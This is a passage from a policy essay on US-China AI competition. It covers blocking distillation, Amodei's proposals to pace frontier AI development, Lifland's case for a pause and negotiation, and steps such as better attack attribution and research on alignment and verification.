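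Blocking distillation is a cautious form of protection because it does no damage in China, is easy to reverse, and can begin with a company closing fraudulent accounts. But together with limits on chips, it closes two of the peaceful routes by which China has kept up. If China then falls much further behind, its government may have more reason to consider sabotage. Chinese commentators argue that more American restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, the measures may delay China for a while but leave Washington with less to offer or withhold later.

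Washington could reduce that risk by saying what it wants in return for easing the restrictions. A demand that companies stop using fraudulent accounts would give Beijing something specific to do. If Chinese officials believe the aim is to keep China permanently behind, they have little reason to cooperate on distillation or anything else.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

Some proposals for restraint have come from the leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing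 the Frontier Essay*, also lists evaluators with employee-like access to the companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Under that limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

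Such a wait would use up part of the American lead. If the lead is six months and China keeps its pace, three waits of 60 days or two of 90 would erase it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depended heavily on American models, because they would have less to learn from during the wait.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project answers that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that it was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume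 as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's point about the lead applies here, since a slowdown of a few months might fit within the lead but one of several years would not. Beginning with a unilateral pause is riskier, because China could use the time to catch up while the talks continued. But a pause might reassure Beijing more than a verbal promise would, because the United States would be giving something up.

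Amodei's speed limit could be useful in either case. If Congress made it law, every American developer would have to comply, and Chinese officials could see that the United States had accepted a limit on its own progress. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen in America. They would probably want a way to check compliance themselves before accepting a similar limit. The plan also faces opposition at home. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the industry shape regulation for its own benefit.

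### Steps that help under most views

People who disagree about MAIM or an American race for superintelligence can still agree on some policies, most clearly better attribution, which Mueller considers desirable without qualification. In the table at the start of this section, raising the chance of identifying an attacker from 5 to 40 percent makes an attack less attractive whatever else the leader does. Better attribution also makes the leader less likely to punish the wrong country.

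The leader should also look for its own weak points, since Mueller warns that the most important ones may not be the most obvious. An exercise might show, for example, that several companies depend on the same supplier of cooling equipment. Stocking spare parts and adding a second supplier would reduce the harm from both accidents and sabotage, and no rival could reasonably see these steps as preparation for an attack.

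Governments can plan their response before a crisis. Participants in the RAND exercise on rogue AI agents included a detailed advance plan among their priorities, according to Smith and colleagues. A plan could list the precautions to take while investigators are still unsure of the cause, so that officials don't have to choose between doing nothing and retaliating on a guess.

Officials can also avoid overstating what AGI will do, which requires little sacrifice from a government. They should not hide real dangers either, because a rival that discovered them later would have less reason to believe anything else the leader said. Talks about narrow shared dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, also let each government find out whether the other keeps small agreements before either has to rely on a large one.

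Delaney recommends research on alignment and on verification, whatever one thinks of MAIM. Alignment research could shorten the slowdown that safety requires. Verification research would let governments enforce joint limits if they ever wanted them. Engineers would need time to develop and test the methods, and both countries would have to trust the results, so this work has to begin well before either government is ready to sign an agreement.
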